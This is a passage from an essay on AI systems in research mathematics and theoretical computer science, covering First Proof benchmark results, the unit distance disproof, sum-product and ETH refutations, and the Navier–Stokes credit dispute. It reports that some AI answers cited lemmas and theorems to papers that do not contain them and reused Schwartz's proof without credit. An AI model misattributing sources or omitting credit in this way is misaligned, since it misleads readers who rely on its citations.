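|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $36–951 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $189–757 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $8–16 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $61–198 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer. Technical faults lowered two of the scores. ProofCouncil produced nothing for Problem 6 because OpenAI's service kept failing, and timeouts corrupted Momus's run.

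The time people had spent on a problem was a poor predictor of how well the AI systems would do on it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent four or five months on the work behind Problem 6, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11. A referee said its proof followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Larry Guth solved Problem 4 in about two weeks, working a third of the time, but none of the systems solved it. ChatGPT's answer relied on a theorem almost equivalent to the problem, which it attributed to a paper by Guth that does not contain it. Throughout the batch, the answers tended to explain routine steps in great detail and hard ones only briefly.

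Problem 2 was a variant of a question about how short a strip of paper can be and still make a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. Richard Schwartz had recently answered the original question after working on it on and off for about four years. He guessed that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years. He said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his proof. Two of them never cited him, although they reused his labels for the parts of the figure. Adapting a proof to a new setting is real mathematical work, but these answers are not evidence that the systems could have found the original idea.

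ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 5 is better evidence of originality. The problem was to prove that an equation for a randomly disturbed quantity has unique long-run behaviour, which had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks. ProofCouncil found a different proof for $313, with a stronger intermediate step than theirs.

### A problem about voting

Problem 3, by Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov of ETH Zurich, concerns weighted sums of random variables, but it is easier to picture as a shareholders' vote. The shareholders own fractions w₁, …, wₘ of a company, which add up to 1. Each votes yes with probability p, independently of the others, so on average a fraction p of the shares votes yes. Write vᵢ = 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. For which p does

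Pr[w₁v₁ + … + wₘvₘ ≥ p] ≥ p

hold, however the shares are divided?

Companies with two or three owners rule out most of the larger values of p. If two people own half each and p lies between 1/2 and 1, the yes vote reaches p only if both vote yes, which has probability p², less than p. With three equal owners and p between 1/3 and 1/2, at least two must vote yes, which has probability 3p² − 2p³, again less than p. Apart from 1/2 and 1, only values up to 1/3 are left.

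If p = 1/n, the inequality always holds. Suppose each shareholder gets one of n colours at random. The colours' holdings add up to 1, so at least one colour owns 1/n or more. Each colour is equally likely to own that much, so red does with probability at least 1/n. If the red shareholders vote yes and the others no, each shareholder votes yes with probability 1/n, independently of the rest, as in the problem.

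Milojević and Sudakov extended this to p = k/n by letting k of the n colours vote yes. The argument works if, however the shares are divided among the colours, at least a fraction k/n of the possible groups of k colours own k/n or more of the shares. The Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is almost forty years old, implies this whenever n is at least 4k. Nobody has proved the conjecture in full, but Alexey Pokrovskiy proved a weaker version, which was enough to settle the voting problem for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. The two contributors regarded spotting this connection as their main idea, and thought it made a nice note but not a breakthrough.

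None of the four systems made the connection. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for p = 1/n and also for p = 2/n when n is at least 6, which seems to be new. It also derived a colouring condition equivalent to a case of the old conjecture, but did not recognize the equivalence, so it could not use Pokrovskiy's theorem. The UCLA harness and ChatGPT each relied on two lemmas that were not in the sources they cited, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one of UCLA's. Momus reproduced a published argument for 1/n without citing it and conjectured that the only other value of p that works is 0. ProofCouncil's result refutes this conjecture because it includes p = 2/7.

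ProofCouncil's answer passed and counts as one of the seven successes, although it settles only part of the question. The human answer also settles only part, and neither answer fully covers the other.

### The scores since September

*Scientific American*'s headline "AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet" was a fair summary in June but out of date by October. Early that month, the organizers tested five systems on ten new problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) announced on 14 October that ProofCouncil had solved nine and that OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra, working alone, had solved seven. Together, the five systems solved all ten.

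This time, wrong answers lost marks. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, a harness from Anthropic, solved three problems and submitted nothing for five, while a harness called MerLean solved four. The fifth system ran on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download. It solved no problems and cost about $2,000 to run.

GPT-6 Astra cost $36 for the whole batch, or less than $4 a problem. ProofCouncil, which now used GPT-6 Astra among other models, cost $1,888, so the last two problems were expensive. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) had already shown how much repeated attempts help. Forty-nine mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions with known answers. After one attempt by each of five models, 41 questions remained unsolved. Twenty attempts by each of three models reduced that number to 16, and two slower models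 reduced it to two.

The writing improved less than the mathematics. Referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and in seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative marks for exposition, which supports Tao's view that finding a proof and explaining it are separate stages.

First Proof can no longer show how strong the best systems are, because by October OpenAI's unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is far harder than anything in the three batches. Success rates are still much lower on open problems than on First Proof's. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models a budget of $300 for each of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the other models solved none. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's release of 6 October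 contained results, some of them partial, on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems its model had tried, or about 9%.

The First Proof scores better predict what happens when a mathematician gives a public model a lemma from a paper in progress. Public models usually returned a wrong proof in February, but by October they usually returned a correct one for the price of a coffee, though with poor citations. That changes beginners' prospects more than the famous theorems do, because supervisors give graduate students lemmas of this size to learn on.

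### People chose every problem

People chose the problems in all of these tests. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) introduces a test that samples conjectures at random, but the conjectures still come from human mathematicians. The First Proof organizers acknowledge that they test only the last and best-defined part of research. They point out that before Perelman could prove the Poincaré conjecture, Thurston had to find a new way of thinking about shapes, and Richard Hamilton had to invent an equation that describes how shapes change. In their June report, Abouzaid and colleagues write that they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

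Problem 7 in the June batch shows how much of the work can go untested. Sucharit Sarkar and two colleagues had defined a new kind of space, built from the ways of pairing up letters in a word. The question was whether such a space can always be shrunk to a point, and the answer is no. Sarkar wrote that the novelty lay in the definition, and that the space's properties were fairly easy to work out once one understood it. This was the only problem that all four systems solved.

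Many mathematicians, including Charles-Albert Lehalle, conclude that people will continue to choose problems and make definitions. Sergiu Klainerman, who works on the mathematics of black holes, argues for this with an example from algebra. In the 1820s Niels Abel proved that no general formula built from ordinary arithmetic and roots solves equations of degree five. Évariste Galois then assigned each equation a group describing the symmetries of its solutions, and showed that the group's structure determines whether such a formula exists for that equation. Abel settled a question, while Galois introduced a concept that changed algebra and is now used throughout mathematics. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, sees no evidence that AI can do what Galois did.

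He gives two reasons for doubting that it soon will. Language models learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking behind them. Their training also rewards progress towards a specified goal, and he asks what goal could have led to calculus or general relativity. Thurston's foliation papers support the first point, since even expert readers could not work out from them how he thought. The second is weaker, because a system trained on narrow goals may acquire abilities that its designers did not specify. Klainerman allows for unexpected abilities, but only within a space of possibilities fixed in advance.

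In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Gangloff (2026) tries to identify that limit. Programs that search for mathematical objects can propose and score thousands of candidates, but only after a person has told them what kind of object to look for. In 1936 Alan Turing turned a clerk following a rulebook into a mathematical object, the Turing machine. He had no list of candidates to search, because nobody had thought to define the clerk's routine mathematically. Gangloff accepts that a program could score definitions by how many theorems follow from them, but he thinks this would still not explain where a new kind of definition comes from. He presents his account of how current models work as a conjecture.

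Some of his evidence is already out of date. In August, he observed that AI's successes had mostly been counterexamples and constructions. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, and most of the others prove or disprove general statements. His main claim still holds, because a general theorem about concepts that people supplied is not itself a new concept.

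Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects AI to get past this limit too. He ended his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians that July by predicting, according to Klainerman, that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics and would propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as prove theorems. The computer scientist Boaz Barak also expects AI to take over these parts of the work. Klainerman calls the forecast irresponsible, mainly because it demoralizes young mathematicians. It may well do so, but that doesn't affect whether the forecast is true. His better objection is that solving famous problems, however hard, does not show an ability to pose them.

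The two sides disagree most about whether progress in proving theorems will carry over to making definitions. Public models went from solving two problems in ten to seven between February and October, so the fact that no system has yet made a useful definition is a weak reason to think that none will. But proofs are unusually easy to train on, because a checker such as Lean can check at once whether one is right. The value of a definition becomes clear when other people find uses for it, which can take decades. Gangloff suggests counting the theorems that follow from a definition instead. Tsimerman's timetable is plausible if that count is a good enough substitute; otherwise, progress on definitions could lag well behind progress on proofs.

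Direct evidence is scarce. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-written by Tao, still lists generating conjectures and concepts as a priority for future work. First Proof incidentally produced a few small examples, including Momus's false conjecture about the voting problem and ProofCouncil's partial theorem for 2/n, which nobody had specifically asked for and the referees considered new.

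Problem 9 came closest to asking for a definition. Sylvie Corteel and John Lentfer wanted to know what a family of whole numbers from algebra counts, as 10 counts the pairs that can be chosen from five people. A solver had to invent objects and prove that the numbers count them. Three AI systems succeeded, each with different objects, and none used those in the human solution. Of the AI answers, the referees liked ProofCouncil's best, though they found it more contrived and less natural than the human one, as well as simpler. They thought the other two were slightly unnatural, and one of those paired a permutation with a partition that had no real connection to it.

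So in June, AI systems could already invent correct definitions when told what the definitions were for, but experts preferred the human one on grounds of taste. The organizers could build a test from problems like this and have referees judge the definitions without knowing who had made them. The test would measure first impressions, though, and mathematicians would still have to wait to see which definitions people used.

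## Unit distances and minimum spanning trees: what people add to an idea found by AI

People had already solved every First Proof problem before a machine tried it. But in May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a famous question that mathematicians had failed to settle for 80 years. Some mathematicians then checked the proof, some shortened it, and some used its idea on other questions. By November computer scientists were doing the same with AI results, several of which appeared each week.

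### How often the same distance can occur

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Three points can form an equilateral triangle with unit sides, so all three pairs count. A second triangle on one side makes a rhombus, with four points and five pairs. Extending the rhombus into a strip adds one point and two pairs with each triangle, so five points have seven pairs and six have nine. Seven points can do better than a strip, because six triangles fit exactly around a point to form a hexagon, whose centre and corners have 12 pairs. No arrangement of three to seven points has more pairs than these.

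If n points are spaced one unit apart along a line, they form n − 1 pairs at distance 1, and a large square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found many more pairs in the grid by looking at a longer distance. Because 3² + 4² = 5², a point well inside a large grid has 12 others at distance 5: four along its row and column, and eight that are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other. Each pair has two ends, so this makes about 6n pairs. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns the distance 5 into 1. The distance √1105 gives even more pairs, because a point well inside the grid has 32 others at that distance.

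We can see why 1105 works so well by treating each grid point as a Gaussian integer, a number a + bi in which a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The prime factors of 1105 are 5, 13 and 17, and each splits into two Gaussian factors: 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i) and 17 = (4 + i)(4 − i). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a grid point at distance √1105 from the origin. There are eight ways to choose the factors, and rotating each result by quarter turns gives 32 points in all.

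More primes give more neighbours, but they also lengthen the distance, and the grid has to be wide enough to hold it. Erdős balanced these two effects and got n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, for some constant c. As n grows, this eventually exceeds 1,000n but falls below n^1.001, because c/log log n shrinks towards zero. He conjectured that no arrangement could improve on the grid by a fixed power of n. He also showed that there are never more than about n^(3/2) pairs, using the fact that two circles of radius 1 cross at most twice. Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered this bound to about n^(4/3) in 1984, and nobody has improved the exponent since.

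In 1982 Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof, and he later raised the prize to $500. Noga Alon of Princeton believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry has thought about the problem.

### The same trick in other number systems

On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics but had been testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. The paper has no human author, but the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Lijie Chen ran the model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the result.

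Nine mathematicians explained the proof in a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Erdős had used more and more primes in a single number system, the Gaussian integers, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and used increasingly complicated number systems.

Among the numbers a + b√2, where a and b are whole numbers, 1 + √2 has a counterpart, 1 − √2, which obeys the same rules of addition and multiplication. Numbers in larger systems, called number fields, have more counterparts. In the fields that the construction uses, each number has f different complex values, which serve as its coordinates in a space of f complex dimensions.

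The construction collects the field's whole numbers, divided by a fixed denominator, that fall inside a window of fixed size in that space. It also uses special numbers whose f coordinates all lie at distance exactly 1 from zero, so adding a special number to a collected one moves every coordinate by one unit. Finally, it keeps only one coordinate of each collected number, which gives a set of points in the plane with many unit distances.

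Suppose the window contains n = A^f points and each has on average B^f partners at unit distance, after allowing for partners that fall outside the window. Since B^f equals n^(log B/log A), the number of pairs is about

n^(1 + log B/log A).

The extra exponent does not depend on f. So if B is greater than 1, the advantage over n stays a fixed power of n as the sets grow, which Erdős thought impossible.

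The special numbers come from choosing factors, as in the grid. In a suitable field the prime 101 splits into f pairs of factors, so the number of choices grows exponentially with f even though the prime stays the same. This gain could be cancelled because some choices of factors do not correspond to an actual number in the field, and because the whole numbers of a large field may be spread so thinly that few fall in the window. Work by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich in the 1960s gives an infinite sequence of fields in which neither loss grows too fast.

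The model's proof gave no value for the extra exponent. A direct calculation from the mathematicians' simplified version gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. With an exponent that small, and ignoring constant factors, the number of points needed to double the number of pairs per point would have about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Will Sawin of Princeton soon raised the exponent to 0.014114.

### Why people had missed it

Sawin gives a reason why even a specialist might have given up. The natural way to generalize the grid is to pick one other number field and let the window grow. He worked out that this gives Erdős's original bound again, whichever field one picks. Someone who tried a few fields would have seen no sign that the choice mattered, and so had no reason to try an infinite sequence of them.

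Jacob Tsimerman briefly looked for a counterexample himself, using a varying family of fields whose degree stayed bounded. He also thought of letting the degree increase but found this "very scary", because such constructions are complicated and often fail. He suggests that AI systems may have an advantage here because they "can play for longer and in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed.

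Arul Shankar, a number theorist, read the model's chain of thought, the text it generates while working on a problem. The model spent most of it trying to build a counterexample, although nearly all experts believed the conjecture. It moved quickly through a wide range of ideas until it reached the right one, then worked that one out methodically. Shankar concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them through.

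Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, misheard the news and spent an evening believing that the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved the next morning to learn that it had found a counterexample. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he did not claim that this had happened.

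To make the comparison more precise, Gowers proposes measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, since an expert without the hints could try every possible set. For unit distances, the hints include looking for a counterexample and using fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. He guesses that the whole list is short, and thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010 proof of the closely related distinct distances conjecture would need a much longer one because it relied on several surprising ideas. He calls this wild speculation, and nobody has yet measured a proof this way. He also says he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation.

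Melanie Matchett Wood went furthest in crediting people. She believes that if the experts behind the companion paper had met a month earlier to look for a counterexample, and had spent as long on it as they later spent on the model's proof, they would have found one. Her claim depends heavily on that condition. Looking for a counterexample is itself one of Gowers's hints, and Tsimerman had already looked for one, though only briefly. Wood agrees that without the model, no one would have had a particular reason to assemble the group.

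*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a team of AI agents, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, that later arrived at the same central construction as OpenAI's result after 15 rounds of exploration. The run began after OpenAI's result had shown that the problem was worth the effort.

### What the checkers added

Sellke and Sawhney asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the number theory it used. He was soon convinced and spent the following weekend looking for improvements. The human version that Alon and colleagues published takes only a few pages. Victor Wang, one of the nine, thinks people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer argument.

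Sawin made the team's largest simplification by using one prime many times, whereas the model had used many ordinary primes once each and had to show that the fields could accommodate enough of them. The team also found that the model's argument did not need its delicate balance, because published work by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna already gave fields in which infinitely many primes split as required. According to Wood, this work was among the closely related research that the model's paper did not cite properly. She points out that when a human author omits such a reference, colleagues assume the author did not know the work, but they do not give a model trained on the literature the same benefit of the doubt.

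Sawin also tested the method on distinct distances and on unit distances in three-dimensional space. In both cases, he found that the available gain was too small to outweigh the losses, a limitation the original proof did not identify.

Bloom asked whether the result had taught anyone something about geometry, and answered "a moderated yes". The result showed that deep number theory is more relevant to such questions than anybody had suspected. But a proof of the conjecture would probably have required new geometric tools, and the counterexample supplied none. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, similarly conceded in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model had not invented something fundamentally new.

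### From distances to sums and products

Interest in the problem rose at once. The day after the announcement, Dustin Mixon asked on MathOverflow what the true exponent is. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) continued the effort in June. In *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, Senger (2026) published work that he had mostly done between 2015 and 2021 and then shelved. He had been trying to show that the upper bound of n^(4/3) is too high, and had got stuck.

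The most important paper to follow in May applied the idea to a different problem. Adding two numbers from 1 to 10, which may be the same, gives only 19 different sums, but multiplying them gives 42 different products. The powers of 2 from 1 to 512 give 55 sums but only 19 products. Erdős conjectured that for any large set of N numbers, at least one of the two counts must be close to N², or more precisely must exceed N^(2 − ε) for any fixed ε above zero once N is large enough.

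Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, built arbitrarily large sets of N real numbers for which the number of distinct sums and the number of distinct products both stay below N^(2 − c). They sketch an explicit calculation that gives c = 0.00000087. Their basic method, multiplying every number in a set with few products by every number in a set with few sums, was already known. It falls short among ordinary whole numbers because a set with few products, such as the powers of 2, spreads out exponentially fast. A number field of high degree can contain far denser sets with few products, because they can extend in nearly as many directions as the field has dimensions. The result does not cover sets of ordinary whole numbers, the case that interested Erdős most.

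Bloom and colleagues write that the unit distance counterexample inspired them to try fields of large degree. They discussed ideas with GPT-5.5 Pro early on, and it suggested a lemma, a few lines long, that replaced a harder theorem. Otherwise the proof, including its main ideas, was almost entirely their own. Their proof needed much less number theory than the unit distance proof. This is good evidence that people can learn a method from a machine's proof and apply it to a new problem, though two of the four had already spent weeks working with colleagues to understand that proof.

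In July, about two months after the human disproof became public, an agent built on GPT-5.5 Pro also disproved the conjecture for real numbers. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) describes the runs as autonomous, and its human author used GPT-5.5 models to help understand the agent's proofs before verifying them. By July, then, a public model could do a version of the work four specialists had done in May to extend the AI's idea, and could help explain the result.

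### Why Erdős problems suited AI

Bloom runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, which number more than a thousand. Most are short, need little background to understand, and have a definite answer. Some are famous, but many had received little attention, so solving one might take only a known technique that nobody had tried. AI companies could also run a model on the whole list and count the solutions.

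Litt contrasts this with how people work. A mathematician follows curiosity to a few questions and tries to understand them deeply, while the most productive AI mathematics up to May had come from trying entire lists of problems. At GPT-6 Astra's 3% success rate in the August trial and a cost of up to $300 a problem, trying a thousand problems would yield about thirty solutions for at most $10,000 each. A graduate student choosing a thesis problem can't accept a 97% chance of failure the way a company can.

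In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The model had instead found the solutions in existing papers. Bloom explained that his site marked a problem "open" when he personally knew of no solution. He called the post a dramatic misrepresentation, and Weil deleted it.

Finding those papers let the site correct its entries, but it was not the same as solving the problems, and it took someone who knew what "open" meant on the site to tell the difference. For the unit distance problem, OpenAI had outside mathematicians check the proof before it announced anything. On 16 April, after some people concluded from AI's early successes that Erdős problems were trivial, Bloom had published a list of the ten best, including unit distances. He did not expect one of them to be solved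 a month later.

### A spanning tree in linear time

The same pattern appeared in theoretical computer science in the autumn, and one group there has described its own share of the work unusually plainly. Suppose an electricity company wants to connect a set of towns and knows the cost of each cable it could lay between two of them. The cheapest set of cables that connects every town is a minimum spanning tree. Otakar Borůvka published a method for finding one in 1926, with Moravia's power network in mind.

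A simple method is to sort the cables by cost and go through them from the cheapest, laying each one unless it would join two towns that are already connected. Sorting takes most of the time. It needs about m log m steps for m possible cables, while merely reading the list takes about m. Computer scientists wanted to know whether an algorithm could find the tree in a number of steps proportional to m, which they call linear time. By the 1990s they had an algorithm that did so using random choices. The best one without randomness took longer by a factor that grows so slowly that it is at most 4 for any network anyone could build.

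On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a linear-time algorithm that makes no random choices. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that AI "entirely generated" the main ideas, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They used OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. Aaronson adds that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the problem.

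Removing a factor of at most 4 saves hardly any time in practice, so the result is valuable almost entirely for what people learn from it. An older result strengthens this point. In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm and proved that, up to a constant factor, no other method that works by comparing costs and makes no random choices could be faster. They could not say how fast it was. If the new algorithm also works only by comparing costs, then theirs has run in linear time since 2002, and people would only now have learned this about an algorithm they already had.

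Verifying and clarifying the argument was therefore much of the three authors' work, even though they did not come up with the main ideas. A reader who has only the machine's argument can learn that linear time is possible, but may not learn why. The authors' own short statement does not describe the draft they started from, so it is hard to judge from it how much they improved the argument.

### Simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

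Four weeks earlier, AI had overturned an assumption on which hundreds of papers depended. The assumption concerned 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Each condition gives values for three variables, and at least one of those values must be right. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false values meets every condition. With n variables, trying every assignment takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Better algorithms had reduced the number of steps to about 1.3ⁿ, which is still exponential.

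In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, which says that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Other researchers used it to show that many more problems are hard. They proved that a fast algorithm for one of these problems would give a fast one for 3-SAT, so if ETH holds, the problem has no fast algorithm.

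OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic released its own soon afterwards. Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from less important factors, OpenAI's algorithm takes

2^(C · n · log log n/√(log n))

steps, for some constant C. The fraction log log n/√(log n) tends to zero as n grows, so whatever c one chooses, the exponent eventually falls below cn.

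OpenAI supplied a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that was still enough to refute ETH, so nobody needed another proof to be sure. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted one anyway by 28 October, two days after the announcement. Both accepted a weaker bound in exchange for a simpler argument, and Fortnow advised readers to start with O'Donnell's. Bernardo Subercaseaux noticed that the result also implies an algorithm slightly faster than 2^T for any problem whose solutions a standard machine can check in time T. OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, another leading complexity theorist, to verify and study the proof.

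A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reprints their statement on AI. They write that the main ideas behind the constructions were their own, but that they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem, explore definitions, turn sketches into formal arguments and improve the writing. Khanna's group got its main ideas from the machine and did the clarifying itself, whereas Mazor and Pass supplied new ideas for a simpler proof of a theorem that machines had already proved.

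Other people worked out how much the refutation changed. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number the paper does not give. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. He also read the formal statement that Lean had checked and confirmed that it means what it should. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) analyses the other refutation and finds that no algorithm of its type would beat earlier methods for general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. It also points out that the refutations disprove a second published hypothesis, about satisfying as many conditions as possible, which neither company's paper mentions.

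The largest repair concerns the results that assumed ETH. Those results may still be true, as Fortnow notes, but they are no longer supported. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose basing them on an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) of 1990. They prove that SH is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are not nearly that fast, because √(log n) grows more slowly than any power of n. The usual kind of hardness proof still works under SH but gives a slightly weaker conclusion. For example, where ETH implied that a problem needs 2^(cn) steps, SH might imply only that it needs more than 2^(n^0.99).

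### A top result almost forgotten

ETH attracted many helpers partly because many people had built on it. Most results have no such following, and by late November even major ones were competing for readers. On the day Khanna's group posted its algorithm, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different. Specialists regard this conjecture, which dates from the late 1970s, as a warm-up for P versus NP. Aaronson described those proofs at length and discussed the spanning trees at the end of his post.

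The following day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then less than a week old, already felt like last week's news. He also mentioned an AI-assisted paper by Yupan Liu that would have been a top result of 2025, but that he had almost forgotten within days of its appearance.

Liu's theorem, QIP(2) = PSPACE, is about how much a person with a quantum computer can learn from a powerful but untrustworthy expert. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. John Watrous showed in 1999 that the expert can convince the person of the answer to any such problem with three messages. Liu showed that two messages are enough, one question and one reply.

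Aaronson works on quantum computing and writes one of the field's most widely read blogs, so he is among the people most likely to notice such a theorem. One person's remark in an extraordinary week is thin evidence about a whole profession, but he had said something similar on 8 November. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, he wrote that he could no longer cover every important AI result and had made an exception for this one because his name was on it. If other experts choose the same way, people will carefully read only the proofs that somebody already had a stake in.

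### How long the work will last

Checking has changed fastest. In May, people had to read the unit distance proof to know that it was correct. By October, a proof as important as the ETH refutation came with a Lean file, and people only had to check, as Szeider did, that the formal statement matched the intended theorem. Khanna's group still verified its algorithm by careful reading, but probably more by choice than because of any limit of the tools.

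AI is also starting to simplify proofs. Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-author on the blog Computational Complexity, predicts in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that people will read the new proofs, fix them where necessary and write enlightening versions, which will take time. But he also reports that Fortnow asked Anthropic's Claude for a clearer version of one of OpenAI's proofs and got one. Gowers expects that AI will soon also be very good at building theories and asking interesting questions. The July disproof of the sum-product conjecture suggests that people's lead over AI in extending an AI's idea may last weeks or months.

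It seems, then, that mathematics will need this work only briefly. But the work also leaves someone understanding the proof. Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). As a new graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours on a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad, until he was satisfied that he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, his supervisor, Michael Sipser, stopped him and asked for the intuition, which Fortnow didn't have. He really understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it, building on another by Alexander Razborov.

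Fortnow learned by rewriting the proof himself, which no machine could have done for him. But he started from Razborov's better version, and an AI system might have given him such a version in 1985, along with answers to his questions. Machines could make this kind of understanding quicker to reach, but people would still have to want it enough to do the work. Mazor and Pass did that work for ETH, a hypothesis that several proofs had already refuted, but it was one of the most widely used assumptions in their field. People will be less likely to write a second proof of a theorem such as Liu's, which even a specialist almost forgot within days.

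## The Navier–Stokes proof and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes proof settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each in 2000. Only Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture had settled one before. OpenAI announced the result at noon on 8 September 2026. By then, a mathematician who had been working on a closely related problem had already published a complaint about the company's conduct. Within days, mathematicians across Europe and America were arguing about who deserved the credit.

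### Can a fluid reach infinite speed?

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to every point of a fluid. For a fluid whose density is always 1, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, and the left-hand side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as it moves. The right-hand side gives the effects of the pressure p, the friction between neighbouring parcels (ν is the viscosity), and an external force f, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The second equation means that the fluid is incompressible. When ν is zero, there is no friction, and these become the Euler equations.

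Suppose the motion starts out smooth, meaning the velocity has derivatives of every order. It might stay smooth forever, or the speed at some point might grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. No real fluid can do this, so the equations would stop describing fluids at a blow-up.

The risk of blow-up comes from the term (u·∇)u, in which the velocity multiplies its own rate of change. A single number u that obeys du/dt = u² behaves similarly. If it starts at 1, then u = 1/(1 − t), which is 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and infinite at time 1. Friction counteracts this growth. Adding a friction term gives du/dt = u² − u, and u then decays towards zero if it starts between 0 and 1, but still blows up if it starts above 1. In a fluid, the two effects compete at every point and every scale at once, and since Jean Leray's work in 1934 nobody had been able to determine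 which one dominates.

Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description of the problem. It contains four statements, and a proof of any of them would count as a solution. Under statements A and B, the motion always stays smooth when no external force acts. Under statements C and D, which OpenAI proved, the motion can break down, and a smooth external force is allowed. A and C could both be true, because a fluid's motion might break down under some external force yet always stay smooth without one.

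At first sight, allowing a force makes the problem trivial. One can choose any flow at all and define f as whatever is needed to balance the equation. The catch is that f must be smooth. In the one-number version, du/dt = u² + f, choosing u = 1/(1 − t)² requires a force that itself becomes infinite at time 1. But take u = 1/(1 − t) + (1 − t). Then

du/dt = 1/(1 − t)² − 1 and u² = 1/(1 − t)² + 2 + (1 − t)².

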